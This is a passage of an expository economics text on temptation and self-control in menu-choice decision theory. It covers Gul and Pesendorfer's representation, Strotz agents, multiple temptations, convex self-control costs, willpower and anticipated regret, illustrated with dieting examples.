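When the preferences in the axiom are strict, they reveal what happens at noon. If A is strictly better than the union, B must have brought in a stronger temptation. If the union is also strictly better than B, she must be resisting that temptation, since someone who gave in would do just as well with B alone. Gul and Pesendorfer therefore say that she has self-control at a menu if it is the union of two menus, one strictly better than the whole and the other strictly worse. They prove that, given the formula, this is equivalent to either of two other conditions:

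- None of the options she would choose from the menu is among the most tempting ones.
- She strictly prefers some smaller menu from which she would make exactly the same choices.

The second condition separates self-control from commitment, which economists had often treated as the same thing. She commits when she picks the salad bar in the morning, and she exercises self-control when she leaves the burger alone at noon. She may need both on the same day, since even a vegetarian restaurant may serve a tempting dessert. The condition also makes the testable prediction that some people will pay to remove an option they would not have taken. Lipman and Pesendorfer knew of no study that had tested for self-control in this sense, but a later laboratory experiment, *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, set out to identify such people.

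### From the axioms to the formula

Gul and Pesendorfer's first theorem is that a ranking of menus satisfies the four axioms exactly when the formula represents it for some continuous and linear u and v. Any ranking the formula represents is easily shown to satisfy the axioms. The converse is harder to prove, because the first three axioms provide only a linear U, from which u and v must be constructed.

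Finding u is immediate, because it is just U applied to singleton menus.

To find v, take a pair {a, b} in which b tempts her and she resists, so that {a} is strictly better than {a, b} and {a, b} is strictly better than {b}. If the formula is right, this pair is worth u(a) + v(a) − v(b). Replacing b with a slightly different temptation therefore changes only the last term, and the change in the menu's value measures the change in temptation. For any lottery z and a small probability δ, Gul and Pesendorfer define

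v(z) = [U({a, b}) − U({a, (1 − δ)b + δz})] / δ.

Let a be the salad, b the burger and z the sandwich, with δ equal to one tenth. The new temptation is a gamble that gives a burger nine times out of ten and a sandwich otherwise. Its temptation utility is 4.8, so the menu's value rises from 5 to 5.2. The formula for v gives −0.2 / 0.1 = −2, and the sandwich is indeed 2 less tempting than the burger. (This calculation sets the burger's own temptation to zero, which is harmless because adding a constant to v changes nothing.)

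Replacing the burger with the sandwich outright would give the wrong answer. The menu {salad, sandwich} is worth 8, so the difference would be −3. She would eat the sandwich, and the menu's value would reflect the sandwich's commitment utility instead of the cost of resisting it. The probability δ must be small enough that she still resists, whatever z is.

It remains to show that v is linear and that, apart from a constant, it does not depend on the choice of a, b and δ. Both facts rest on a lemma about mixing two pairs in which she resists the more tempting option. Suppose she also resists cake in favour of fruit, and {salad, burger} is mixed half and half with {fruit, cake}. The mixture contains four gambles, but only two matter. She will choose the even chance of salad or fruit, and the even chance of burger or cake tempts her most. By the lemma, the mixed menu is exactly as good as the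 menu containing only these two gambles. The temptation of a mixture of lotteries is therefore the corresponding average of their temptations.

Some rankings contain no pair in which she resists temptation. If no option ever tempts her, v can be zero everywhere, and the formula reduces to the benchmark. If the worse option in every pair tempts her and she always gives in, v = −u works, and she values each menu by its worst option. Continuity rules out a ranking that has both pairs without temptation and pairs in which she gives in, but none in which she resists. Gradually mixing a pair without temptation into one in which she gives in moves the pair's value from that of its better option to that of its worse option. Some mixtures must therefore have a value strictly between the two, and in those she resists.

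The formula now holds for pairs. To extend it to larger menus, Gul and Pesendorfer prove that for every finite menu A,

U(A) = the maximum over x in A of the minimum over y in A of U({x, y}).

The proof uses only Set Betweenness, which implies that a union of menus is never worse than the worst of them or better than the best. Let m be the number on the right, and let x* be an option that reaches the maximum. Every pair {x*, y} is then worth at least m, and the union of these pairs is A, so A is worth at least m. Conversely, every option x belongs to some pair worth at most m, since otherwise the maximum would be higher. The union of these pairs is also A, so A is worth at most m.

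For the menu of all three dishes, the pairs have the following values.

| x | With salad | With sandwich | With burger | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 10 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Sandwich | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Burger | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The highest number in the last column is 6, the value the formula gave for the whole menu. She chooses the sandwich, and the burger is the option that lowers the value most when paired with it. Reversing the order of the minimum and maximum gives the same number, here and in general. The two steps resemble the moves of two players with opposed interests, which is one reason the model is read as describing two selves. Substituting the formula for pairs into the lemma gives the formula for all finite menus, and continuity extends it to infinite ones.

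The representation is also unique up to adding constants to u and v and multiplying both by the same positive number, as long as she wants commitment at some menus but not at every menu with more than one option. Self-control costs are therefore in the same units as commitment utility, and an observer can measure them. With the numbers above, the menu {salad, burger} is worth 5, and so is committing to a lottery that gives the salad with probability one sixth and the burger otherwise. She is indifferent between the two, so having to resist the burger is as bad for her as a five-in-six risk of having to eat it.

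### When resistance is too costly

Economists already had the idea that people might bind themselves against their own later wishes. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a man who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and gives less weight to dates further from the present. Strotz asked whether the man would still want to follow his best plan later if nothing unexpected had happened.

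Strotz proved that the man keeps to his plan if every extra year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion, because 1957 then has the same importance relative to 1958 whether he decides in 1956 or in 1957. With any other discount function, he will generally want to revise the plan. Strotz suspected that most people naturally overvalue the near future, so they resolve to start saving next month and then put it off again.

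A person who foresees this can precommit, as Strotz did when he had his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though he gave up interest by doing so. A person who cannot precommit can use what Strotz called consistent planning, which means looking for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

Consistent planning is a limiting case of Gul and Pesendorfer's model. Hold u fixed and multiply v by a larger and larger number. Resisting any given temptation becomes more and more expensive, until she gives in. In the limit she always takes the most tempting option, and she values a menu by

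U(A) = the maximum of u(x) over those x in A for which v(x) is highest.

A person with this utility is a Strotz agent, who always gives in to temptation later and foresees this when she chooses a menu. If several options are equally tempting, she takes the one with the highest commitment utility. She finds the union of any two menus exactly as good as one of them. The option she will choose from the union is the most tempting one there, so she would also choose it from the original menu that contains it, and that menu is worth as much as the union.

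Continuity fails in the limit. Suppose plain rice is exactly as tempting as the salad but has a commitment utility of only 4. A Strotz agent values {salad, rice} at 10, because she breaks the tie in favour of the salad. Replace the rice with a gamble that gives a burger with probability one in a million and rice otherwise. The gamble is very slightly more tempting than the salad, so she takes it, and this negligible change in one option reduces the menu's value from 10 to 4. For someone who can exercise self-control at the original cost, the same change would reduce it by five millionths.

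Gul and Pesendorfer therefore weaken the continuity axiom. A menu's value may drop suddenly as its options change, as in the rice example. But if every menu in a sequence is at least as good as some menu B, the menu they approach must be at least as good as B too. This requirement forces ties to go to the better option. With two further conditions that keep u and v continuous, they prove that her ranking satisfies the weaker axiom and the other three exactly when she is either a Strotz agent or fits the self-control formula. A Strotz agent never weighs u against v, so the two can be rescaled separately, and her choices show only which options are more tempting, not how strong a temptation is.

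The discontinuity causes more trouble when she has to choose repeatedly. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, build on an example by Peleg and Yaari to show that Strotz's model may not be well defined when there are infinitely many levels of consumption. They address this by approximating a Strotz agent with one who has self-control but a very high cost of using it. The approximation can account for any finite set of choices that fits Strotz's theory, so the two cannot be distinguished with finite data.

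The best-known Strotz agent is the quasi-hyperbolic discounter, who gives extra weight to immediate rewards. Lipman and Pesendorfer express this model with a commitment utility u and a temptation utility v. Suppose she can have a small reward worth 10 in period 2 or a large one worth 15 in period 3. Her commitment utility multiplies the later reward by 0.9, which makes it worth 13.5, so in period 1 she wants to wait. Her temptation utility multiplies it by a further 0.6, which makes it worth 8.1, so in period 2 she takes the 10. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter wants to commit exactly when she would otherwise reverse her choice.

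With the same u and v in the self-control formula, she is tempted but does not reverse her choice. In period 2 the large reward has a total of 13.5 + 8.1 = 21.6 and the small one a total of 20, so she waits. Her cost of self-control is 10 − 8.1 = 1.9, so she would still prefer to have only the large reward available. An experimenter who looked for temptation only in reversed choices would not detect hers.

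### What she chooses at noon

The theorem and its four axioms concern only how she ranks menus in the morning. The formula suggests that she will maximise u + v at noon, but the axioms don't require it.

Gul and Pesendorfer make the informal argument for Set Betweenness precise by supposing that she ranks pairs consisting of a menu and the option she takes from it. She can then compare eating a salad at the salad bar with eating the same salad at a restaurant that also serves burgers. If she strictly prefers the first, they say the burger tempts the salad. They assume that, for a fixed choice, removing other options never hurts her. They also assume that if the burger tempts the salad, the salad does not tempt the burger, and that a new option can make a given choice worse only if it tempts everything already on the menu. With a mild continuity condition, these assumptions imply that her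 ranking of menus satisfies Set Betweenness.

They then show that if her ranking of menus also fits the self-control formula, y tempts x exactly when v(y) is greater than v(x), and she chooses whatever maximises u + v. A Strotz agent maximises v and uses u only to break ties. These results also assume that an option with the lowest possible commitment utility tempts nothing, and they depend on Independence. Without Independence, a person could satisfy every assumption about temptation and still choose the salad over the burger from one menu and the burger over the salad from another.

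This larger ranking helps explain the model, but much of it is unobservable. If she eats the salad, no experiment can show whether she would rather have eaten the burger or the sandwich with all three on the menu. Gul and Pesendorfer therefore state their main theorems in terms of menus.

Lipman and Pesendorfer reach the same conclusion about noon with a shorter argument. They use the Sophistication axiom, which requires that if adding an option makes a menu strictly better, she chooses that option from the larger menu. Adding the sandwich to {salad, burger} raises the menu's value from 5 to 6, so she must eat the sandwich, which does have the highest u + v of the three. Unless she never benefits from an extra option, the axiom implies that she maximises u + v at every menu.

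At noon she maximises a single fixed utility function, u + v, so her behaviour then is indistinguishable from standard rational choice, as Spiegler (2011) points out in *Comments on "Behavioral" Decision Theory*. Only her choice *between* menus reveals the temptation, as with the man who avoids restaurants that serve rich food.

### Comparing two people

Gul and Pesendorfer also use people's preferences over menus to define when one person is more tempted, or has more self-control, than another. Ann has a greater preference for commitment than Beth if Ann would strictly prefer to drop some options from every menu where Beth would. Ann has more self-control than Beth if Ann has self-control at every menu where Beth does.

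Each comparison corresponds to a geometric condition on the utilities. The preference for commitment depends on how far u and v disagree. Ann has the greater preference for commitment exactly when each of Beth's two functions is, up to rescaling, a weighted average of Ann's two, so that the indifference curves of Beth's u and v both lie between those of Ann's. If Ann's u and v share a best option on a menu, that option is also best under any weighted average of them, so Beth has no reason to drop anything from a menu that Ann is content with.

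To compare Ann's self-control with Beth's, we compare their functions u + v, which determines what a person chooses, and v, which determines what tempts her. Ann has more self-control exactly when the indifference curves of Beth's u + v and v both lie between those of Ann's u + v and v. A person resists temptation less often when the ranking that determines her choices is closer to the one that determines what tempts her.

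Suppose Ann has the numbers from the salad and burger example, and Beth has the same commitment utility but twice the temptation utility. Doubling v does not change which options are most tempting, so both women have a reason to drop options at exactly the same menus, and neither has the greater preference for commitment. But Ann has more self-control, because she resists the burger while Beth, for whom its temptation utility is 10, eats it. One person can even have both a greater preference for commitment and more self-control than another, so a strong preference for commitment does not imply weak self-control.

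Dean objects that the model cannot represent a further comparison that seems meaningful. Ann and Beth might have the same long-run preferences and feel the same temptation, but Ann might have more willpower. In the model, u and v already determine how each woman ranks menus and what she chooses, so willpower has no separate role. Beth's doubled v could equally represent a stronger craving or a weaker will.

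### Would removing the burger help her?

Strotz doubted that this kind of question has an answer. Economists usually judge a person's welfare by his own preferences, but someone whose discounting makes him revise his plans has different preferences at different dates. "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals", Strotz wrote, and weighing one against another raises the same problems as comparing different people. He likened these successive selves to brothers who share an estate. Each year the eldest divides the income and then dies, leaving the next brother in charge. If the eldest ties up the estate in a trust, he gets what he wants by overriding the brothers who would have decided later.

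Strotz suggested letting people bind themselves for dates at least a couple of years away, since someone in the 1950s is as good a judge as anyone of the competing claims of his 1960 and 1970 selves. He was more worried about decisions that bring immediate pleasure but cause harm later.

Gul and Pesendorfer assume instead that her preferences stay the same from morning to noon. In their model she has a single ranking, which covers both the menu she faces and what she chooses from it. If removing the burger makes her better off according to that ranking, she is better off without qualification.

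Their 2005 paper compares the two readings using an example about saving. A consumer chooses between a liquid asset, which she can spend in period 1 or period 2, and an illiquid one, which forces her to consume little in period 1 and a lot in period 2. She strictly prefers the illiquid asset, although she would consume a lot in period 1 if she had the liquid one.

| | Her ranking in period 0 | Her ranking in period 1 |
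|---|---|---|
| Changing selves | Illiquid with low consumption = liquid with low consumption > liquid with high consumption | Liquid with high consumption > liquid with low consumption = illiquid with low consumption |
| One consistent ranking | Illiquid with low consumption > liquid with high consumption > liquid with low consumption | The same as in period 0 |

On the first reading, the illiquid asset benefits her period-0 self and harms her period-1 self, while on the second it benefits her in both periods. If she holds the liquid asset, her best choice is high consumption because the self-control cost of resisting it is too high, but she would be better off if high consumption had not been possible.

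Both readings fit everything she does. They differ on whether, in period 1, she would rather be holding the illiquid asset, and by then she can no longer choose between the assets. Gul and Pesendorfer favour the consistent reading because it makes policies easy to evaluate. Under that reading, we can tell whether a tax on early consumption would help her by asking whether she would vote for it when it is introduced. But this convenience is not evidence that the woman eating the burger wishes it had not been on the menu. For people who always give in, the welfare claim is an assumption about how to interpret their choices.

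The case for removing a temptation is stronger when people would resist it anyway. If a woman would eat the salad whether or not the restaurant serves burgers, removing the burger doesn't deprive her later self of a meal. If she will still pay to go to a salad bar, a model in which her tastes merely change between morning and noon cannot explain why, since she eats the same lunch either way. A model with self-control costs can explain it, because removing the burger saves her the cost of resisting it. Similarly, an illiquid asset could sell for a higher price because it removes a temptation, even if its owners would never have spent the money early.

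### Does v measure temptation?

An observer calculates v from how someone ranks menus, and interpreting v as a measure of craving requires a psychological assumption. Other explanations can fit the same numbers. Dean considers a Strotz agent who is unsure whether she will be tempted. If she expects to choose the salad one day in six and to give in to the burger on the other five, she values the menu {salad, burger} at 10/6 + 20/6 = 5. The woman who always resists at a cost of 5 gives the menu the same value, although the Strotz agent never resists temptation. The option with the higher v also need not be a vice. Lipman and Pesendorfer apply the formula to people who give money when they meet a beggar but would cross the street to avoid the meeting. For these people, v gives more weight to giving than u does, and resisting the pressure to give is costly.

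Dekel and Lipman's *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory* (2009) answers objections of this kind by separating a model's story from its predictions. The first step in modelling temptation is to define it by behaviour, such as strictly preferring {salad} to {salad, burger}. A representation theorem then identifies exactly which choices would contradict the model. The story can neither confirm nor refute the predictions, but it can affect how much people trust the model in new situations, and it helps them see how to extend the model. Dekel and Lipman agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that an implausible story does not refute a model, but add that it may still be a reason to have less confidence in the model's predictions.

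This reply works well for the two women who both value the pair at 5, because their behaviour at noon differs along with their stories. One always orders the salad and the other usually orders the burger. The reply works less well when the story determines which data count as evidence. Noor (2005), in *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference*, argues that this happens in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, because it requires a person to rank menus when nothing tempts her. Suppose a dieter is already tempted by the burger when he books a table. He may then choose the restaurant that serves both meals over the salad bar, and under the model, that choice would mean he has no wish to commit. An observer would need to know how he *would* rank the restaurants without temptation, which his actual choices may never show. Noor's real-world example is addiction treatment, where patients who say they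 want a drug that would help them abstain often fail to take it.

Spiegler finds the assumption of a calm first period reasonable for temptation, but not for some other motives that economists have studied with menus, such as regret. People feel temptation mainly when its object is close and tangible. Being offered a credit card, for example, is much less tempting than seeing an expensive gadget in a shop window with the card already in one's pocket.

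Noor uses the same observation to develop another way of finding out what a person thinks is best. In typical experiments, people choose $20 now over $30 in a month, but $30 in two months over $20 in one month, because delay weakens the temptation of the smaller reward. Noor therefore proposes looking at how someone ranks two options as both are delayed further and further, and taking the limit of those rankings as her *normative preference*, her view of what she ought to choose. Differences between this ranking and her actual choices then indicate temptation. The method doesn't require a period in which she is free of temptation, but it does assume that distance removes temptation and leaves her other reasons for choosing unchanged. The published version, *Temptation and Revealed Preference* (Noor 2011), models an agent whose ranking of menus is itself subject to temptation, so temptation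 can stop her from making the commitment that would protect her from it.

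## Several temptations, rising costs and other reasons to want fewer options

In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, the self-control cost depends only on the most tempting option on the menu and is proportional to the temptation resisted. The first property rests on Set Betweenness and the second on Independence. Some dieters violate one axiom or the other even though their behaviour seems natural, and some people want a short menu for reasons unrelated to temptation.

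### Two snacks are worse than one

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, describe a dieter who would like to commit to broccoli but may find chocolate cake or potato chips on the menu. She might well rank four menus as follows:

{broccoli} > {broccoli, cake} > {broccoli, chips} > {broccoli, cake, chips}.

This ranking violates Set Betweenness. The last menu is the union of the two before it, so it should rank between them, but she ranks it below both.

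One natural explanation is that she doesn't know which craving she will have. If she wants something salty she can ignore the cake, so a menu with one snack tempts her only on some days, while a menu with both tempts her every day. The other is that she knows exactly what she will feel, but finds two snacks harder to resist than one. Dekel and colleagues write a formula for each explanation and apply both to the same numbers.

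| | Commitment utility u | Temptation v₁ (salty craving) | Temptation v₂ (sweet craving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cake | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Chips | 0 | 6 | 0 |

In the first formula, each craving has probability one half, and she averages the value that the self-control formula gives under each. The menu {broccoli} is worth 3. With {broccoli, cake}, she happily eats the broccoli if her craving is salty and gives in to the cake if it is sweet, so the menu is worth 1.5. With both snacks available she always eats one of them, and the menu is worth 0. (The two menus with one snack tie here, but a small change in the numbers would separate them.)

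In the second formula, both temptations work on her at once:

U(A) = max (u + v₁ + v₂) − max v₁ − max v₂,

where each maximum is over the options in A. The menu {broccoli} is again worth 3, but a menu with one snack is worth −1 and the menu with both is worth −5. She eats the broccoli every time, at a self-control cost of 4 for one snack and 8 for two.

The second formula oddly implies that she would rather have only cake than choose between cake and broccoli. Committing to cake is worth 0, but giving in and eating it when broccoli is also available would still cost her 2, because broccoli appeals to her salty craving more than cake does. Dekel and colleagues think it more natural for the cost to vanish once she gives in, but they mention reasons why it might not. She may have spent effort on a failed attempt to resist, feel guilty, or be torn over which snack to give in to.

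In their other example, the snacks are low-fat frozen yogurt and high-fat ice cream. The dieter prefers {broccoli, yogurt} to {yogurt}, because she may stick to her diet. She also prefers {broccoli, ice cream, yogurt} to {broccoli, ice cream}, because the yogurt is a less fattening way to satisfy a craving. The self-control formula cannot allow both preferences. Under that formula, adding broccoli to the menu {yogurt} can improve it only if she would choose broccoli over yogurt. She would then never eat yogurt when broccoli was available, so adding yogurt to a menu with broccoli could only tempt her.

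The preferences make sense together if she is tempted only half of the time. Let the commitment utilities of broccoli, yogurt and ice cream be 6, 4 and 0, and their temptation utilities 0, 6 and 8. On calm days she eats broccoli whenever she can. On the other days she eats the yogurt if there is any and otherwise the ice cream. The menu {broccoli, yogurt} is then worth 5 and {yogurt} is worth 4, while adding yogurt to {broccoli, ice cream} raises its value from 3 to 4. (The paper prints 5 for the last menu, but its formula gives 4, and the ranking is the same.)

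Dekel and colleagues observe that people often commit themselves more tightly than they turn out to need, or not tightly enough. Someone who knew exactly what would tempt her would make neither mistake. Guarding against one temptation can also make another harder to resist. For example, someone who locks up her savings to avoid overspending may find it easier to put off a house repair.

### Two axioms in place of one

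Dekel and colleagues replace Set Betweenness with two axioms. The first, desire for commitment, requires every menu to contain an option that the decision maker likes at least as much by itself as the whole menu, so flexibility has no value of its own.

The second is called "approximate improvements are chosen". Suppose that adding yogurt to {broccoli, ice cream} makes the menu better. An option she never takes cannot help her, so she must sometimes take the yogurt, even with broccoli on the menu. She should then sometimes take it from {broccoli, yogurt} as well. Since she thinks broccoli is the better choice, she must strictly prefer {broccoli} to both menus that include yogurt.

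Suppose that adding option y improves menu A, and that B is a smaller menu contained in A. If the best option in B, judged by commitment utility, is strictly better than y, the agent must strictly prefer committing to that best option over facing B with y added. The word "approximate" extends the requirement to any y that is a limit of improving options, since a tie can hide the fact that she would choose y.

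Among rankings with an additive representation on finitely many tastes, exactly those that satisfy both axioms have the form

U(A) = the sum, over all i, of qᵢ × the maximum over x in A of [u(x) − cᵢ(x, A)].

Here qᵢ is the probability of the i-th state of temptation, and cᵢ is the cost of choosing x in that state. Each state has its own list of temptation utilities, and cᵢ is the sum of the amounts by which x falls short of the most tempting option under each utility on the list. Both snack formulas and the yogurt formula are special cases. She may be unsure what will tempt her, but she has only one commitment utility u.

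In the proof, desire for commitment forces each of her positive tastes to respect any agreement among u and the temptation utilities. Suppose that u and all the temptation utilities rank x at least as high as y, but one positive taste ranks y strictly higher. The pair {x, y} would then be worth strictly more than either option alone, which violates the axiom. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, originally about combining the preferences of different people, then implies that each positive taste is a weighted sum of u and the temptation utilities. The second axiom ensures that u has a strictly positive weight in every such sum, so her view of what is best always has some influence on her choice.

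Stovall (2010), in *Multiple Temptations*, studies the case in which each state brings a single temptation:

U(A) = the sum, over all i, of qᵢ × [max (u + vᵢ) − max vᵢ].

In Stovall's formula, someone who gives in completely incurs no self-control cost. The two main axioms specify when a person would want to exclude the option that is worst by her own standards, and when she would want to include a better one. Stovall also proved a conjecture by Dekel and colleagues that a weaker form of Set Betweenness characterises these rankings. This weaker form applies only when every option on one menu is at least as good a commitment as every option on the other. The menus {broccoli} and {cake} meet that condition, so their union must rank between them. In the formula with simultaneous temptations, the union was worse than both menus, and an observer who sees such a ranking can rule out Stovall's formula.

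Guilt and pride are harder to model. Suppose a dieter knows that she will take the yogurt whenever it is available. She may prefer {yogurt, ice cream} to {yogurt}, because turning down the ice cream makes her feel virtuous. She may also prefer {yogurt} to {broccoli, yogurt}, because passing over the broccoli makes her feel guilty. The second preference fits the general formula, though not Stovall's. The first violates desire for commitment, since she benefits from having the ice cream available and refusing it. Dekel and colleagues suspect that an adequate model of such feelings would have to go beyond additive representations.

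A dieter's ranking of menus also doesn't determine whether she resists temptation at all. Dean's Strotz agent eats the salad one day in six, but she values {salad, burger} exactly as a woman who always resists the burger does. This example is typical, because Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, prove that every ranking with a formula like Stovall's also fits a Strotz agent who is unsure what will tempt her. To construct the agent in Dean's example, suppose she will maximise v + tu at noon, where t is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. With the earlier numbers, she picks the salad when 10t is greater than 5 + 4t, so t must be above five sixths, which happens one day in six. She also values every other menu as the woman who resists the burger does.

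### Being unsure what is best

All of these dieters know what they ought to eat. *Temptation with uncertain normative preference* (Stovall 2018) considers one who does not, perhaps because she has read conflicting health studies. Giving each state its own commitment utility uᵢ, as well as its own temptation, would represent her uncertainty, but with plain menus the resulting formula is no more restrictive than the general additive model. Any list of positive and negative tastes fits it, because an observer can pair each negative taste with any positive taste and call the difference a commitment utility.

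The woman who was unsure whether she would want the vegetarian meal or the fish also wanted to avoid hamburgers. Hamburgers may tempt her on the days when she wants the vegetarian meal, or they may tempt her on the days when she wants fish. Her commitment utilities differ between these two readings, but every menu has the same value under both.

Stovall therefore adds a middle period, so that the agent first chooses a set of menus, then a menu from that set, and finally an option from the menu. The common advice that overspenders freeze their credit card in a block of ice illustrates the timing. An overspender who carries the card in her wallet chooses between low and high spending in the shop. Cutting it up commits her to low spending. If she freezes it, she can decide at home whether to thaw it, after learning what she needs but before seeing anything tempting.

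Two axioms describe a person who likes the frozen card. In the first period she never minds having more menus to choose from, so freezing the card is at least as good as cutting it up. And she is at least as happy to choose between two menus in the middle period as to face their union in the last, so freezing is also at least as good as carrying the card. Together with more standard axioms, they lead to a formula in which she learns her state i in the middle period and then picks the menu with the highest self-control value:

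U(X) = the sum, over all i, of the maximum over menus A in X of [max (uᵢ + vᵢ) − max vᵢ].

This depends on all the uncertainty being resolved before any temptation arrives. Stovall admits that this assumption looks stark, but thinks some difference in timing is plausible for many real choices, such as setting a budget at home and spending it in a shop. The extra period also helps when the decision maker does know what is best, because her rankings of sets of menus then identify her temptations uniquely, which rankings of plain menus do not.

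### When resistance gets harder

Other economists kept Set Betweenness and gave up Independence. Noor and Takeoka (2009), in *Uphill Self-Control*, value a menu by

U(A) = the maximum over x in A of [u(x) − φ(max v − v(x))],

where max v is the temptation utility of the most tempting option in A. The function φ turns the gap in temptation between that option and her choice into a self-control cost. It is zero when there is no gap, and it is increasing and convex, so each further unit of resistance costs at least as much as the one before. If φ(c) = c, the formula reduces to Gul and Pesendorfer's.

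Suppose φ(c) = c²/5, and the salad and burger still have commitment utilities of 10 and 4 and a temptation gap of 5. Resisting the burger costs 25/5 = 5, so {salad, burger} is worth 5, as before. Mixing this menu half and half with {salad} gives a menu that contains the salad and a lottery with equal chances of salad and burger. The gap halves to 2.5, but the cost falls by three quarters to 1.25, so the mixed menu is worth 10 − 1.25 = 8.75. Independence would require the average of 5 and 10, which is 7.5.

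The usual defence of Independence assumes that she doesn't care when the coin is tossed, but here she has good reason to. A toss before she orders would cost her 5 half the time, or 2.5 on average, while a toss afterwards always costs her 1.25.

Rising costs also change what she chooses at noon. Her options again include the sandwich, which has a commitment utility of 8. Its temptation utility is 3, between the salad's 0 and the burger's 5.

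| Menu | Salad, net of cost | Sandwich, net of cost | Burger, net of cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {salad, sandwich} | 8.2 | 8 | – | Salad |
| {salad, sandwich, burger} | 5 | 7.2 | 4 | Sandwich |

A diner prefers the salad to the sandwich, but when a burger is added to the menu, she takes the sandwich as a compromise. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, which rules out choosing the salad over the sandwich from one menu and the sandwich over the salad from another. Someone who maximises a fixed function such as u + v could not choose this way.

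Noor and Takeoka replace Independence with weaker axioms that keep u and v linear and make a menu no worse when a milder temptation replaces one she was resisting. Convexity has separate axioms. Suppose she resists the burger and values some commitment exactly as much as {salad, burger}. One convexity axiom requires that mixing {salad, burger} with any single lottery be at least as good as mixing that commitment with the same lottery. The comparison of 8.75 with 7.5 is an example. An observer can recover φ only for gaps that she sometimes resists, because when a gap is too large she gives in and exerts no self-control.

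### Allais's paradox as a failure of self-control

The same effect can explain a puzzle about risk. In experiments, people typically choose $3,000 for sure over an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second pair of options divides both chances of winning by four. Under expected utility, this cannot change anyone's choice. Economists call the reversal the common-ratio effect, a form of the Allais paradox.

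Suppose a woman's commitment utility is the expected amount in thousands of dollars, and safe money tempts her. Let her temptation utility be 0 for nothing, 9.5 for $3,000 and 10 for $4,000, and let φ(c) = c²/5, as before.

| Choice | Advantage of the $4,000 gamble in u | Temptation to resist | Cost of resisting | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for sure, or 80% chance of $4,000 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.45 | $3,000 |
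| 25% chance of $3,000, or 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.03 | The $4,000 gamble |

Cutting the chances to a quarter cuts the advantage of the gamble to a quarter, but it cuts the cost of resisting the safer option to a sixteenth. If φ were linear, both would fall to a quarter, and she would make the same choice in both cases.

The explanation assumes that caution is the temptation and that she would rather take the risk. A ranking of menus can test this. She values a commitment to the 80 per cent gamble at 3.2 and the choice between it and the sure $3,000 at only 3, so beforehand she would want the sure option removed. Someone who takes the $3,000 simply because she dislikes risk would not want it removed.

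Noor and Takeoka apply the same reasoning to an experiment on patience by Keren and Roelofsma, who found that the usual reversals between a small early reward and a larger late one tend to disappear when both rewards are uncertain. People then choose the larger, later reward throughout. Convex costs predict this if a small chance of immediate money is much easier to resist than the certainty of it. Noor and Takeoka do not claim that convexity is the cause, which would take further experiments to establish. Fudenberg and Levine independently arrived at convex costs from evidence that self-control is a limited mental resource.

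### Cravings and willpower

Resistance might also get harder because a strong temptation sets off a craving. Noor and Takeoka (2015), in *Menu-Dependent Self-Control*, keep the cost proportional to the temptation gap but let the price of each unit depend on the menu:

U(A) = the maximum over x in A of [u(x) − ψ(max v) × (max v − v(x))].

The function ψ never decreases as the strongest temptation on the menu grows, so a large slice of cake can make a dieter crave sugar and settle for a small slice. An experiment by John List on generosity seems to show a similar pattern. Subjects could give up to $5 of their own money to another person, and gave $1 on average. When List also let them take $1 from the other person, few took it, but the average gift fell to nothing. Having a more selfish option seems to have made it harder for subjects to be generous.

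This model and the convex one make different predictions about the other form of Allais's paradox, the common-consequence effect. People choose $1 million for sure over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they choose a 10 per cent chance of $5 million over an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Replacing an 89 per cent chance of $1 million with nothing in both options turns the first pair into the second. The temptation gap between the options stays the same, so the convex model predicts the same choice in both pairs. In the menu-dependent model, resisting becomes easier because the strongest temptation has shrunk from a certain $1 million to an 11 per cent chance of it, so she can choose the chance of $5 million.

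Lipman and Pesendorfer compare the menu-dependent model with the compromise effect from consumer research, in which adding an extreme option at either end draws people towards the middle one. In the model, adding a larger dessert pushes the dieter towards the small one, but adding an even healthier and duller dish does not push her towards the healthy one. Lipman and Pesendorfer knew of no evidence for or against this asymmetry.

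In Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren (2019), in *Willpower and compromise effect*, self-control is free until it runs out. The agent has a stock of willpower w, and from a menu A she chooses the option with the highest u(x) among those for which

max v − v(x) ≤ w.

With w = 5, she eats the salad from the menu of salad, sandwich and burger. With w = 3, she cannot choose the salad from this menu and eats the sandwich, though she could still choose the salad if there were no burger. With w = 1, she eats the burger. An agent with a very large stock is the benchmark agent, and one with a stock of zero is a Strotz agent. The model is a limiting case of convex costs, with φ equal to zero up to w and infinite beyond it.

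Dean objected that willpower had no separate role in the self-control formula. This model gives willpower its own symbol, w, but halving w has the same effect on choices as doubling v, so a weak will and a strong craving still lead to the same choices. Masatlioglu and colleagues build the model from a ranking of single options and the choices made later, without a ranking of menus, so they can apply it to people who don't foresee their own weakness. For example, a car-rental firm might profit from showing such a customer a luxury car that neither expects her to take, because turning it down for the mid-size upgrade takes less willpower than turning it down for the basic car she booked.

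### Anticipated regret

A person may also want fewer options because she expects to wish she had chosen differently. Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, models someone who chooses from a menu *before* she learns her tastes. If w(x, s) is the utility of option x under taste s, she values a menu by

U(A) = the maximum over x in A of the expected value of w(x, s) − K × [max w(y, s) − w(x, s)],

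where the inner maximum is over all y in A. The bracket is how much better she could have done with the same menu, and K measures how much that bothers her.

In Sarver's example, a diner is equally likely to have either of two tastes. Beef is worth 4 under the first and 2 under the second, while chicken is worth 1 and 4. Committing to beef is therefore worth 3 on average, and committing to chicken 2.5. If a restaurant serves both, she orders beef, but half of the time she finds that chicken would have been better by 2. Her average regret is 1, which is weighted by K, so the menu is worth 3 − K. She averages her possible regrets, whereas the minimax-regret rule minimizes the largest one.

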